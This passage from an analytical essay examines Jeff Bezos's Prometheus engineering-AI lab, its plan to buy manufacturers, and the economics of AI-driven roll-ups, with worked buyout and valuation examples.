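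It is also uncertain whether one system can do all of these things. An anonymous early Prometheus researcher quoted by 宇航猿 said there was no such thing as "one general engineer" because the field was too broad. Bajaj argues that real products already combine the disciplines. Even the radio module in a phone has to work electrically, stay cool and survive being dropped, so a tool that models only one kind of physics will miss problems that the others cause. Both may be right, because a phone needs several kinds of physics, but the physics of a phone is of limited help in designing a chemical reactor. If Prometheus ends up with a separate model for each industry, the tools could still be very useful, but it would have to spend heavily on data and testing again for each new industry.

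### Whether language models could do the same work

In June, David Faber of CNBC asked why a large language model from OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't eventually do what Prometheus is trying to do. Bezos replied that those models are good at knowledge work, such as coding and mathematics, but that they have learned from text on the internet and engineering needs different data. Just before that, when Faber asked what set Prometheus apart, Bajaj had said that nobody builds a bridge or a jet engine through words. An engineer has to understand shapes, how they fit together, and how forces inside them change over time.

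According to 宇航猿, Bezos said at the November event that if you locked Newton, Einstein, Maxwell and three other great physicists in a room and told them to build a toaster oven, they would probably have no idea how to do it. You can't use Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, to work out which hinge will survive being opened 10,000 times.

The comparison is a good argument against relying on textbooks alone. It is less persuasive against current language models, because a physicist with a workshop and a thousand attempts would probably produce an oven, and these models can similarly write programs, operate other software and learn from the results.

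In *LLMs for Engineering* (2025), Simonds connected language models to a rocket simulator and had them design model rockets to reach a set altitude or land at a precise spot. Leading general-purpose models had extensive knowledge of rockets but made poor use of the simulator's feedback, and their designs stopped improving before they matched those of human experts. Simonds then trained a small language model by rewarding it for designs that did well in the simulator, and its designs beat those of both the larger models and the experts.

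This supports Bezos's claim that reading isn't enough. But the winner was still a language model, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that engineering needs an entirely different kind of AI. The larger models in the test date from early 2025, and the much stronger ones released since then may no longer get stuck at the same point. The experiment also took place entirely in simulation, and model rockets are far simpler than jet engines.

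A language model also did well at CAD after training on the right data. *CAD-Coder* (2025) describes a model that takes a picture of a part and writes the code to draw it. Doris, Alam and colleagues trained it on about 163,000 pairs of pictures and code. In their tests, its code was always valid, and its shapes were closer to the originals than those of much larger general models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It also drew some objects from photographs, which it had not trained on. The tests judged accuracy only by shape, so an accurately drawn bracket could still be too weak to hold a load.

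Prometheus may combine the two approaches, using a language model to plan the work and talk to the engineer while surrogates predict the physics. It bought General Agents, whose software operates a computer, and the system in the helicopter test took instructions in ordinary language. If it does combine them, its main advantage over OpenAI or Anthropic would be its data and surrogates, and a rival could try to match it by connecting a general model to another supplier's simulation tools. According to SiliconANGLE, the start-up PhysicsX already automates the simulation of prototypes.

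### Why testing and certification limit the gain

Suppose design and simulation take 4 years of a 10-year programme, and AI makes them 20 times faster. Those 4 years shrink to 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The other 6 years don't change, so the whole programme takes 6.2 years. That is a very valuable improvement, but only a 1.6-fold speedup. Even if design and simulation took no time at all, the programme would still last 6 years.

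When Faber asked whether a ten-year jet engine programme could take as little as one year, both founders said yes. In this example, prototypes, certification and preparing for production would have to fit into the remaining 0.8 years, so they would also need to go 7.5 times faster.

Recent jet engine development shows how difficult that would be. GE first ran its GE9X, the engine for Boeing's 777X airliner, in April 2016, and the US Federal Aviation Administration certified it in September 2020. GE says certification took nine test engines and just under 5,000 hours of running. That averages about 23 days per engine, so most of the four and a half years went on other work, such as building the engines, fitting them with sensors, taking them apart for inspection and making changes. In 2019 the tests showed that a compressor part was wearing out faster than expected, and GE had to redesign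 it, which delayed the 777X's first flight.

Better simulation might have caught the worn part before anyone built it, and it is the most realistic way for Prometheus to shorten the later steps. If it removed one round of prototypes and saved 2 of the 6 remaining years, the programme in the example would take 4.2 years instead of 6.2. Bajaj told CNBC that engineers need better ways to predict whether a design will work.

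Regulators can also accept calculations in place of some physical tests, usually when the maker can show that the same method agreed with earlier tests of similar parts. A surrogate would need the same kind of evidence, which would be hardest to provide for a radically new design because there are no similar parts to compare. This caution is due to the damage a mistake could do. A chatbot's error may waste someone's afternoon, but 宇航猿 points out that an error in an engineering model could burst a valve under pressure, ruin a whole batch of chips or destroy a rocket on the launch pad.

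Bezos expects change to come "piece by piece", with very significant progress within about ten years. The first gains will probably come in products that are quick to build and need little or no certification. A company that makes valves for garden irrigation could print a new design in plastic, test it the same week and start selling it a few months later. A company that makes valves for nuclear power stations could produce a new design just as quickly, but would still spend years proving that it was safe.

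## Why own manufacturers instead of only selling them tools

A software company can sell a design tool to a maker of nuclear valves without running a foundry, and it can sell the same tool to that company's competitors. According to Newser's *Bezos Wants $100B for a 'Manufacturing Transformation'* (2026), a summary of the Wall Street Journal's March article, Prometheus would sell engineering tools as well as improve the companies that the fund buys. Buying manufacturers therefore makes sense only if it brings something that selling tools would not.

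Bezos and Bajaj haven't publicly explained why they would own manufacturers instead of only selling them tools. Sacra suggests that an owner gets access to factories, data that nobody else has and the authority to change how people work, and keeps the savings instead of sharing them with a customer. This is an outside analyst's interpretation, but it fits Axios's description of a holding company whose factories would supply data to the lab and get AI tools in return.

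### What Prometheus trains on

Bezos and Bajaj acknowledged to Axios that there is no "Internet of manufacturing data" comparable to the online text that language models learned from. A foundry may keep its furnace settings on its own computers or in a foreman's notebook, and often nobody has written them down.

In June the founders told Hoffman that their data came from the laws of physics and from the test results of manufacturers they declined to name. "We create that data for the most part ourselves," Bajaj said. Bezos added that some of it came from working with companies that were improving their processes. 宇航猿 reports that Bajaj said in November that the lab's own simulation software produces synthetic training data, and that this greatly reduces the lab's need for manufacturers' sensitive information.

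The founders haven't disclosed how much of the data comes from real measurements, which processes it covers, or what the unnamed manufacturers got in return. Blue Origin's two trials could supply more data, but nobody has reported that the results are used for training.

Bezos has also given mixed signals about whether the data protects Prometheus from competitors. He told CNBC that needing such data made the company "very differentiated". When Hoffman asked him the same day whether the data was proprietary, Bezos said the work was so difficult that "the last thing I'm worried about is moats". If he meant the second answer, he has little reason to buy factories just to keep their data from rivals, though Prometheus may still need that data to make its tools work.

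### What a foundry's records would add

Precision casting is a useful test of the data argument, because Bezos has used it as an example and Sacra lists casting companies among the likely purchases. To cast a turbine blade, workers make a wax copy and dip it in liquid ceramic until it has a thick shell. They melt out the wax, heat the shell and pour in metal. The metal shrinks as it solidifies. If the thin sections freeze first, no more liquid can reach the thick ones, and the shrinkage leaves holes inside them. Insulation around a thin section keeps it liquid for longer, so experienced workers try placing insulation in different spots.

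Engineers have had software that simulates this for decades. But the software needs some numbers that it can't work out for itself, such as how thick a hand-dipped shell is or how fast heat passes from the metal into the ceramic. In *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (2001), Kennedy and O'Hagan set out a widely used way to describe the resulting error. In simplified form:

$$y(x)=s(x)+\delta(x)+\varepsilon$$

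Here *x* stands for the settings, *s* for the simulation's prediction and *y* for what the foundry measures. δ is the simulation's consistent error at those settings, and ε is random variation. If the simulation predicts that 3% of blades will have holes and the foundry finds holes in 8% year after year, δ is 5 percentage points. More synthetic data won't reveal δ, because the simulation generates all of it.

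Suppose the foundry casts 10,000 blades a year and scraps 800. The scrap rate shows only that something is wrong, and X-ray scans show where the holes are. If the foundry also has the settings for each mould, an engineer might discover that 600 of the 800 scrapped blades, but very few of the good ones, came from moulds that stood for more than 40 seconds before pouring, while the simulation had assumed 20. The engineer would have to match each scan to the settings for the same blade to find this, so unlabelled X-rays would be worth far less.

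Prometheus may not need many such records, though. The error in a good simulation is often simpler than the whole process, so a few hundred measured castings might correct a model trained on a million simulated ones. The lab might need hardly any factory data for airflow over a wing, because engineers know the physics well. Casting and welding are harder to simulate because small differences in materials and handling affect the result.

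A new owner also can't recover measurements that nobody took. Many older plants have no digital monitoring, so Bezos would have to install sensors and wait for them to collect data. Some existing records may be off limits. Aerospace foundries often work from their customers' confidential drawings, and American export rules restrict who can see technical data on military parts. A foundry's new owner might not be allowed to send those files to the lab's engineers in London or Zurich.

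The lab could cover Bezos's thousands of manufacturing processes without buying a factory for each one. Buying a $50 million plant for each of 2,000 processes would cost $100 billion, but one plant can use dozens of processes, and Prometheus could offer independent foundries free sensors in exchange for the readings. The need for data could justify buying a few plants with unusual processes, but it is a weak reason to spend $100 billion.

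### Why it is hard to buy the data alone

Suppose a foundry offers Prometheus ten years of matched records for $5 million. The lab can't tell how much the records would improve its model until it has trained on them, and by then it has no reason to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox of selling information in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). The foundry won't want to hand over the records before being paid, since it can't easily remove their influence from a trained model.

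The foundry could get around this by releasing one year's records, letting the lab measure the improvement, and then agreeing on a price for the other nine. Or the lab could train a trial model on the foundry's own computers and take nothing away until it had paid. A sample is riskier if most of the value is in one trick, such as where to put the insulation on a difficult blade, because the sample might reveal it.

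Companies also share data without selling it. In 2017 Airbus and the data-software company Palantir launched Skywise, which collects maintenance and flight data from airlines and predicts which aircraft parts will need replacing. More than 100 airlines have joined without Airbus buying any of them. But airlines don't compete with Airbus, so they risk less by sharing than a foundry would by sharing with the owner of another foundry.

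Buying the whole foundry avoids much of Arrow's problem because most of the price depends on things a buyer can inspect, such as profits, orders and equipment. If the foundry is worth $50 million without its records and Prometheus pays $52 million, it risks only $2 million on data it hasn't seen.

A contract to share data will also have gaps, because nobody can foresee every use of the data. Grossman and Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), and Hart and Moore, in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), built a theory of ownership on such gaps. Whoever owns a furnace decides everything about it that the contract leaves open, so the other side may be afraid to spend money on anything that only works with that furnace.

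For example, suppose Prometheus spends $10 million to adapt a model to the foundry's furnaces, and the model will save $16 million. After spending the money, Prometheus finds that the model needs extra temperature sensors, which the contract doesn't mention. The foundry can refuse to install them until Prometheus offers better terms. If they end up splitting the $16 million equally, Prometheus gets $8 million and loses $2 million overall. If Prometheus expects this, it won't start the project, even though the project would produce a net gain of $6 million. A single owner of both businesses would install the sensors and keep the $6 million.

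But in this theory, buying a company can also weaken the seller's incentive to improve it. The founder of an independent foundry who works out a better way to pour metal keeps the profit. After selling to Bezos, the same person would be an employee hoping for a bonus, and might not bother. So the side whose effort matters more should be the owner. That could easily be the foundry's side if the know-how is in the heads of a few experienced workers, who could resign the day after Bezos bought the furnaces.

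The argument is weaker still because a separate holding company would reportedly buy the manufacturers. The lab and the foundry would still have different owners, with the same $16 million to divide. Bezos could impose a split if he controlled both companies, but investors in either one might sue if they thought he had favoured the other.

### How much faster an owner could move

Manufacturers can take years to start using even a good tool. Sacra points out that aerospace and car companies are slow to choose suppliers and test new systems, and may let AI give advice without letting it influence a design or a machine setting. A software seller may have to persuade engineers, the IT department, quality inspectors and the finance director, any of whom can stop the purchase. An owner can decide in a week, shut down a production line for trials and accept the lost sales.

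This would help most at medium-sized manufacturers, which often have no AI specialists to install such a system or judge whether it works. An owner could send specialists, but a seller can also station its own engineers at the customer's factory and charge a share of whatever they save. A foundry would then pay only if it saved money, which removes one of the main reasons to refuse.

Owning manufacturers would offer less of an advantage if Prometheus could make its tools easier for outside customers to adopt. Factories often use separate programs to draw parts, order materials and plan production, and these programs exchange data badly. Prometheus owns General Agents' software for operating a computer, and Sacra expects this software to let Prometheus work with a factory's existing programs instead of replacing them.

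Owning a factory also doesn't let the buyer overrule its customers. Jet engine makers often approve the process for making a critical part as well as the part itself, so a foundry's new owner may need their consent to change the pouring temperature. An owner would have much more freedom to change processes at a company that makes garden irrigation valves.

Bezos already owns a manufacturer, Blue Origin, where he could order engineers to use the tools. Yet he has kept the lab out of it, saying that the lab "deserves its own special focus", according to GeekWire's *Jeff Bezos describes his $38B startup Prometheus for the first time* (2026). He evidently thinks the manufacturer's own needs might distract a lab inside it. A holding company with dozens of factories could put the same pressure on the lab from outside, with managers at each factory asking the lab to solve their problem first.

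### Selling tools to competitors

Suppose Bezos buys one of two foundries that compete to supply the same engine maker. The other foundry might like the lab's tools, but Sacra says customers upload their design files, performance targets and manufacturing constraints to the product. Bezos could use that information to work out what the competing foundry can make and roughly what it costs to make.

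Amazon has had a similar conflict, since it sells its own goods next to those of independent merchants. The European Commission investigated whether it was using the merchants' private sales data to compete with them. Amazon disputed some of the Commission's conclusions, but in December 2022 it made a legally binding commitment not to use the data that way. Many merchants stayed throughout because Amazon had the shoppers. Prometheus has no comparable hold over a foundry, which can keep using its current software.

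Amazon's competitors have reacted to its cloud business in different ways. Netflix rents computing power from Amazon even though the two compete in streaming. But Walmart told some technology suppliers not to run their services for Walmart on Amazon's cloud, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017. If the lab's tools are good enough, some of its competitors will probably buy them despite the conflict.

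Prometheus could reassure them by running the tools on customers' own computers and promising not to train on their files. But the lab would then lose the data, which was one of its main reasons for getting close to manufacturers. It may have to choose between gaining competitors' trust and learning from its customers' data.

The size of the market is a good reason to choose outside customers' trust. Bajaj told CNBC that the physical economy is worth $70 trillion a year. If $100 billion bought companies with annual sales of $100 billion, they would account for about one seven-hundredth of that, or less if they spent much of their revenue on materials from other firms. Losing many outside customers to help such a small group would be a bad trade for a lab that investors value at $41 billion.

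Bezos may have reached the same conclusion by November, when he reportedly said that manufacturing couldn't be a "walled garden". According to 宇航猿, he also advised companies with unique data not to share it and to guard against leaks. This sounds like an attempt to reassure customers that the lab doesn't need their secrets. But it could also support the case for ownership, because if the best foundries take his advice, buying them may be the only way to learn from their data.

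### General Electric's Predix

In the 2010s, General Electric tried to turn its manufacturing experience into a software business. It made jet engines, power turbines, locomotives and hospital scanners, and ran hundreds of factories. In 2011 it announced a $1 billion investment in a software centre in San Ramon, California. Engineers there developed Predix, a system that collected readings from industrial machines and checked them for waste and early signs of failure.

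GE used Predix in its own operations and opened it to outside companies in the mid-2010s. Jeff Immelt, its chief executive, wanted GE to be one of the world's ten largest software companies by 2020, with $15 billion a year in software revenue. In 2016 GE agreed to pay $915 million for ServiceMax, whose software organises the work of repair crews.

Predix ran into trouble quickly. In August 2017 Reuters reported that GE had called a two-month "time out" that year to fix technical problems. GE had also given up on building its own data centres for Predix and turned to Amazon and Microsoft. In December 2018 it announced that it would move its industrial software into a separate company with $1.2 billion in annual revenue and sell most of ServiceMax. That revenue was 8% of the target for 2020, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same products. GE never completed the separation, and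 much of the business ended up in GE Vernova, the energy company it spun off in 2024.

GE had the advantages that Sacra expects ownership to give Prometheus: its own factories, decades of engineering data and the authority to make its divisions use the software. It reported that digital tools saved it hundreds of millions of dollars a year internally, which would have been a good result for a holding company that only wanted better-run factories. But GE couldn't turn Predix into a product that enough other companies wanted to buy.

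Mistrust may have been part of the reason. GE's competitors had an incentive to keep their machine data away from Predix, and Siemens, GE's rival in turbines, launched its own system. But Predix also had technical faults, and it tried to serve industries with little in common. Finding a fault in a locomotive takes different knowledge from finding one in a hospital scanner. By 2018 GE was also short of money, for reasons mostly unrelated to software. Its experience is therefore better evidence that owning factories doesn't guarantee good software than that owning them drives customers away.

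Unlike GE, Prometheus is starting with AI researchers and no factories. It should have less trouble than GE did hiring good programmers, but it may not know as well which problems on a factory floor are worth solving. It has hired engineers from many industries partly for that reason.

### Minority stakes as a middle course

Prometheus could get some of the benefits of ownership for less money by buying shares in some of its customers, as Bezos reportedly proposed in November. If it bought new shares in a foundry, the money would go to the foundry instead of its owner. The foundry could spend the money on sensors and agree, as a condition of the deal, to share the readings. The founder would still own most of the company and have a reason to keep improving it.

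A stake also reduces the bargaining problem. In the earlier example, the lab spent $10 million and got back only $8 million. If it also owned 30% of the foundry, its share of the foundry's $8 million would add $2.4 million, bringing its total to $10.4 million and making the project worth starting. The lab would need a 25% stake to break even. This works only if the lab itself holds the shares, since a stake held by a separate fund would not help repay the lab's $10 million.

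A minority owner can't give orders, so the foundry would probably adopt the AI tools more slowly than a company Bezos controlled. Competitors would worry less about a 30% stake than about full ownership, but they would still want to know whether Prometheus had a board seat and could see the foundry's prices. The stake is a reasonable compromise for Prometheus if its tools are good enough that the foundry wants to use them anyway, but otherwise Prometheus has little to gain from it.

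Manufacturers can also invest in the company that makes their tools. In 2012 the rival chipmakers Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of ASML for about €3.85 billion. They also promised €1.38 billion for research, including work on the extreme ultraviolet machines that now print the most advanced chips. Their shares carried almost no voting rights, so none of them could use ASML against the others. Bezos told CNBC that he had always looked for investors who were interested in manufacturing and could help improve it. The investors Prometheus named in June were banks, asset managers and venture capital firms, not manufacturers.

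## How a purchase would have to make money

Whether the acquisition vehicle buys 30% of a foundry or all of it, what its investors earn will depend as much on the price it pays as on how much the AI improves the foundry's margins.

### Profit, price and annual return

Buyers often measure a manufacturer's profit by its EBITDA, or earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation is a yearly accounting charge for the wear on machines and buildings, and amortisation is a similar charge for things like patents. EBITDA leaves out interest because a new owner may borrow more or less than the old one. A company with $1 billion of sales and $120 million of EBITDA has an EBITDA margin of 12%.

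The price multiple is the price of the whole company, including its debts, divided by its yearly EBITDA. At 9 times EBITDA, this company would cost $1.08 billion.

The annual return is the steady yearly growth that would turn the money an owner puts in into the money the owner gets out. Over five years:

$$r=\left(\frac{\text{money out}}{\text{money in}}\right)^{1/5}-1$$

If $100 becomes $161, the annual return is 10%.

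### A worked example

Suppose the acquisition vehicle buys this invented company for $1.08 billion and borrows half the price. Its investors put in the other $540 million, plus $100 million to spend on AI, for a total of $640 million. Sales stay flat for five years. The company's cash covers only interest, tax and upkeep, so it still owes $540 million at the end.

If the AI raises the margin from 12% to 15%, EBITDA rises to $150 million. At the same multiple of 9, the company sells for $1.35 billion. After the lenders are repaid their $540 million, the investors get $810 million, which is 1.27 times what they put in, or a return of about 4.8% a year. US ten-year government bonds paid between 4% and 5% for most of 2025, with far less risk.

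In this example, the AI costs $100 million and adds $270 million to the company's value, a return of 22% a year. But the other $540 million earns nothing. The previous owner could have bought the same tools for $100 million and earned the 22% without buying a company. So Bezos needs a reason to think he would get much more out of the tools than the previous owner would.

The calculation assumes no spare cash for paying off debt, which is harsh because the extra profit would probably leave some. If the margin reached 15% after two years, three years of extra profit, taxed at 25%, could pay off $67.5 million of debt, which would raise the return to 6.5%.

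The seller could easily take more than that away. An owner who guesses that the buyer expects to add $270 million of value may ask for half of it. Lenders may not lend more against profits that don't exist yet, so the investors would have to put in the extra $135 million themselves. Their total investment would be $775 million and they would still get back $810 million, a return of about 0.9% a year.

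If the AI fails and the margin stays at 12%, the investors lose 3.3% a year. If the margin falls to 10%, the company sells for a sixth less than it cost, but debt increases the investors' loss to 44% of their money.

Buyout funds often aim for about 20% a year. To earn that here, the $640 million would have to grow to about $1.59 billion. With the debt added, the company would have to sell for $2.13 billion. At 9 times EBITDA, that requires EBITDA of $237 million and a margin of about 24%, roughly double what it was.

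### Growth, a cheap purchase and a better sale

This table shows ways to raise the return besides a higher margin. In every case, the company spends $100 million on AI. The growth cases exclude the cost of any extra machines or stock.

| Case | Money in ($m) | Money out ($m) | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin reaches 15%; buy and sell at 9 times EBITDA | 640 | 810 | 4.8% |
| The same, but sales grow 5% a year | 640 | 1,183 | 13.1% |
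| Sales grow 5% a year, but the margin stays at 12% | 640 | 838 | 5.5% |
| Margin reaches 15%; buy and sell at 7 times | 520 | 630 | 3.9% |
| Margin reaches 15%; buy at 7 times, sell at 9 | 520 | 930 | 12.3% |
| Margin reaches 15%; buy at 9 times, sell at 11 | 640 | 1,110 | 11.6% |
| Margin reaches 15%, sales grow 5% a year; buy at 7 times, sell at 9 | 520 | 1,303 | 20.2% |

A buyer would earn slightly more from 5% annual growth at an unchanged margin than from a three-point increase in margin with no growth. This matters for Prometheus because its tools are meant to help companies develop products faster.

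If the company is bought at 7 times EBITDA and later sold at the same multiple, the return is lower than in the first case, because each extra dollar of profit adds only $7 to the sale price while the AI costs as much as before. The low purchase price pays off if the later buyer pays a higher multiple.

Roll-ups often rely on selling the combined group at a higher multiple of earnings than the owner paid for the individual companies. Suppose an owner buys thirty machine shops, each with $3 million of EBITDA, at 5 times EBITDA, for a total of $450 million. If a buyer will pay 8 times EBITDA for the group, because it is larger and depends less on any one customer, it sells for $720 million. The owner gains $270 million without improving any of the shops. If buyers become more cautious before the sale and will pay only 5 times EBITDA, the gain disappears.

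A holding company that never sells its companies depends on the cash they produce, not on what the next buyer thinks they are worth. In the first case, the extra profit after tax is $22.5 million a year, or 3.5% of the investors' $640 million.

### What "disrupted by AI" does to the price

A company's price depends on the profits buyers expect in future, so fear of AI can lower it long before sales fall. A simple formula shows how strong the effect is:

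$$V=\frac{C}{k-g}$$

*V* is the company's value, *C* is next year's cash after tax and upkeep, *k* is the yearly return buyers require and *g* is the yearly rate at which they expect the cash to grow. Suppose a company will produce $50 million next year and buyers require a 10% return. If they expect the cash to grow by 3% a year, the company is worth $714 million. If they expect AI to shrink the cash by 5% a year, it is worth $333 million.

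A buyer who pays $333 million and stops the decline owns a company worth $500 million. If the decline continues, the buyer still earns the required 10%. But a buyer who pays $500 million, confident that AI will stop the decline, loses a third of that money if it doesn't.

A company may be cheap because it has a problem the buyer can't fix. Software might let a design consultancy do its work with half the engineers, but its customers could use the same software and stop hiring consultants. A foundry may be cheap because its main customer is closing an engine line, and better moulds won't bring those orders back. The best candidate would have a problem the buyer can fix, such as a high scrap rate, and customers who would find it hard to leave.

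Even then, competition can force a company to pass the savings on to customers. In the worked example, AI saves $30 million a year. If rivals get similar tools and customers force prices down by 2%, the company loses $20 million of that. EBITDA ends at $130 million and the investors lose about 0.3% a year. This is awkward for Bezos, because the more widely the lab sells its tools, the sooner the vehicle's companies lose their advantage.

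Some professional buyers think AI-related deals are still too expensive. In Axios' *Pro Rata* (2026), Alex Wolf, the founder of the buyout firm Kingswood Capital Management, said software companies' valuations were too high in August, but he expected them to become attractive soon, particularly as debts came due. Kingswood usually prefers older industries, such as tyre distribution and poultry.

### How much a seller can take

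The seller did very well in the largest purchase by an AI roll-up so far. Long Lake, founded in 2023, buys service companies and installs its own AI software. In May 2026 it agreed to buy American Express Global Business Travel (Amex GBT), which arranges business trips. It completed the $6.3 billion purchase by 1 October, paying with debt and its investors' money, according to TourMaG's *Amex GBT rachetée par Long Lake, spécialisée dans l'IA*.

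Long Lake's price of $9.50 a share for Amex GBT was 60.2% above the last close before the announcement, according to S&P Global's *Long Lake's €5.39B takeover of Amex GBT tops European M&A activity* (2026). For the 534.3 million shares listed in Global Business Travel Group's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), that premium comes to about $1.9 billion, which Long Lake paid before it had improved anything.

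The filing puts yearly EBITDA at about $440 million, after deducting some software costs and including savings expected from an earlier merger. The stock market had valued the company at about 10 times that figure, and Long Lake paid about 14 times. If the market multiple stays at 10, EBITDA must rise by about 43% before the company is worth what Long Lake paid.

Amex GBT's adviser, Rothschild, compared the offer with twelve earlier travel deals and with similar listed companies. The past deals implied a price of $6.00 to $7.50 a share and the listed companies $6.25 to $9.00. The offer was above both ranges. Rothschild was advising the company on whether to accept and chose which multiples to apply, so the ranges are a matter of judgement. American Express, which owned 30%, expected a pre-tax gain of about $975 million, which did not require it to install any AI.

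A family-owned foundry with only one interested buyer might sell for much less. A large aerospace supplier would have its own advisers, who would know how much money Bezos was trying to raise.

### How the lab and the vehicle could divide the rest

The worked example doesn't specify who receives the $100 million for AI. If it goes to Prometheus, the return for the vehicle's investors depends on what the lab charges. They would earn 6.2% a year if it charged $60 million for the same work, but only 3.3% if it charged $150 million.

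The lab's outside shareholders are largely banks, asset managers and venture capital firms, while the vehicle's investors might be mostly sovereign wealth funds. An investor who owned the same percentage of the lab and the vehicle would care little about the price, but anyone with a larger share of the lab would want a high price.

Bezos's stakes are not public. Suppose he owned 30% of the lab and 10% of the vehicle. Each extra $10 million that the vehicle's companies paid the lab would cost him $1 million through the vehicle and bring him $3 million through the lab, before the lab's costs and taxes. If the percentages were reversed, he would gain by having the lab undercharge the companies.

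A yearly fee could also inflate the lab's valuation. An extra $10 million a year in fees would lower a manufacturer's EBITDA by $10 million and, at 9 times EBITDA, its value by $90 million. If investors value the lab at 20 times its sales, the same payment would add $200 million to the lab's value. Together the two companies would look $110 million more valuable, even if the manufacturer's castings were no better. Investors in the lab would need to know how much of its revenue came from companies Bezos controls.

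Once the lab has outside customers, the simplest protection is for it to charge the vehicle's companies what those customers pay for the same tools. Until then, a committee of the vehicle's investors who own no shares in the lab could approve the contract.

A buyer could also pay the lab in shares. In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was taking a stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys accounting and IT firms, and would place researchers and engineers in those firms. An anonymous source told the Financial Times that OpenAI paid no cash and may get part of Thrive Holdings' future returns (techyes, *Openai ownership thrive holdings*).

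This gives OpenAI less reason to overcharge, since its stake loses value if the firms do badly. But somebody still had to decide how large a stake the engineers' work was worth, and Thrive Capital, which set up Thrive Holdings, is also one of OpenAI's top investors, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025). Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, also works for Thrive Holdings, according to PYMNTS's *Thrive Holdings Raises $2 Billion to Buy and Rewire Services Firms*.

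Prometheus would face the same problem with its engineers' time. If its best casting specialist can visit only one foundry this month, Bezos may have to choose between a foundry the vehicle owns and an outside customer that pays Prometheus more.

### How existing AI roll-ups have done

The two main backers of AI roll-ups are Thrive Holdings and General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that funds start-ups to develop AI for a particular service and then buy companies that provide it. In *The Future of Services* (2025), General Catalyst says it aims to double profit margins, often to 30–40%, and raise growth to 10–20% a year. In the worked example, doubling the margin would earn about 20% a year even without the growth.

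Thrive Holdings had more than 70 businesses by August 2026, when it announced over $2 billion in new capital at a $12 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation*). Its accounting arm, Current, has more than 50 firms. Its IT arm, Shield Technology Partners, has about 20, up from nine in February, when it said its 2025 revenue was over $100 million.

Crete, another Thrive-backed group of accounting firms, told Reuters in June 2025 that it would spend more than $500 million on purchases over two years (*Thrive-backed accounting firm Crete to spend $500 million in AI roll-up*, 2025). It now has over 30 firms and more than $300 million in revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026).

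Almost all the published results come from the roll-ups and their backers. Crete's results are in *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026), which staff of Thrive Holdings and OpenAI wrote together.

| Roll-up | What it buys | Reported result | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Lake | Service companies, including managers of homeowners' associations | Productivity gains of 25–30% in managing associations | General Catalyst, August 2025 |
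| Crescendo | Call centres | Gross margins of 60–65% or more as its AI reaches customers | General Catalyst, August 2025 |
| Dwelly | British rental agencies | Double the EBITDA margin where its software is fully in use | General Catalyst, August 2025 |
| Dwelly | British rental agencies | Over 300 homes per manager, up from about 100 | Dwelly, via PYMNTS, August 2026 |
| Crete | Accounting firms | About a third less time on tax preparation | Srinivasan and colleagues, May 2026 |
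| Shield | IT support firms | Help-desk fixes 36 times faster | Thrive Holdings, via Dina, August 2026 |

Crete's result is the most detailed. Its accountants used the software on about 7,000 tax returns in one season. At launch, a quarter of the returns had at least 75% of their fields filled in correctly, but within six weeks 86% did. Srinivasan and colleagues also report about 50% more throughput, which is another way of saying that each return took about a third less time. One accountant cut her preparation time from 180 hours to 15, far more than the average.

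She used some of the free time to call clients and take on new ones. The firm earns more from this only if it finds enough new clients or charges more for the extra service. Srinivasan and colleagues give no profit figures.

Dwelly's figures show how a large gain in productivity can produce a smaller gain in margin. Its 15,000 homes bring in about £350 million of rent a year, or £23,300 each. Suppose Dwelly keeps 10% of the rent and pays a manager £35,000. Going from 100 to 300 homes per manager would save about £233 per home, or 10% of Dwelly's income from it. That would double a 10% margin, so the claims about productivity and margin are at least compatible. But General Catalyst reported the doubling only for agencies that had fully adopted the software, and those may have been the easiest to improve.

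Some of the other claims reveal little about AI. Sourcery's *Inside General Catalyst’s $1.5B AI Roll-Up Engine* reports that some of the companies reached $100 million in EBITDA in under two years. A roll-up can reach that by buying ten companies that already make $10 million each. As Dina points out, nobody has audited Thrive's figures, and the 36-fold improvement has no published starting point. Thrive's $12 billion valuation, about four times the capital it has raised, reflects new investors' hopes. A better test would compare the firms' profits before and after they adopted AI, and then compare them with the profits of similar firms whose owners had kept them.

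### Why factories may differ

An accounting firm spends most of its money on people, many of whom do work that AI can already help with. Suppose wages take 60% of its revenue and a third of the work is tax preparation. If AI saved a third of the time spent on tax preparation and the firm could turn all of that saving into profit, its margin would rise by 6.7 percentage points. A manufacturer that spends 4% of its sales on engineering would gain only 1.3 points from cutting that spending by a third.

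Prometheus promises much larger savings than a third. By 宇航猿's figures, each 12-hour design that Bezos described replaces 5 to 15 years of one engineer's work, worth $1 million to $3 million if an engineer costs $200,000 a year. The company in the worked example would need 10 to 30 such projects a year to save $30 million. Few companies of that size design so many complicated products, and the money is saved only if the engineers leave or do other work that earns as much.

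There may be more to gain on the factory floor. If materials and production cost that company $600 million a year, cutting its scrap rate from 8% to 5% would save about $19 million, nearly two-thirds of the improvement in the example.

Factory machines also wear out. A manufacturer with $120 million of EBITDA might need $50 million a year just to replace them, while an accounting firm with the same EBITDA might need to spend very little on equipment. EBITDA doesn't subtract this spending, so a price of 9 times EBITDA can be a much higher multiple of the cash left over at a manufacturer than at an accounting firm.

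Results would also take longer than at Crete, which could test its software on thousands of tax returns in a single season. A new aircraft part might need three years of design and certification, leaving only two years of sales before a buyout fund wanted to sell the company.

But a manufacturer may find it easier to keep its gains. An engine maker has to approve its suppliers' processes, so it can't switch suppliers as quickly as a client can change accountants after a tax season. A factory with spare capacity can also earn a lot from extra orders, because it has already paid for the building and the furnaces. If the company in the example won $100 million of new orders and spent $70 million on metal, labour and energy to fill them, its EBITDA would rise by $30 million, as much as from the three extra points of margin. For Prometheus, winning orders is a more promising source of profit than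 cutting the engineering payroll.

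## What AI and new owners do to productivity and jobs

A manufacturer usually needs more workers if it wins orders and fewer if it only cuts costs. AI-led purchases of factories are too new for anyone to have measured which happens more often, but economists have used US Census Bureau records to study buyouts and, separately, the use of AI in factories.

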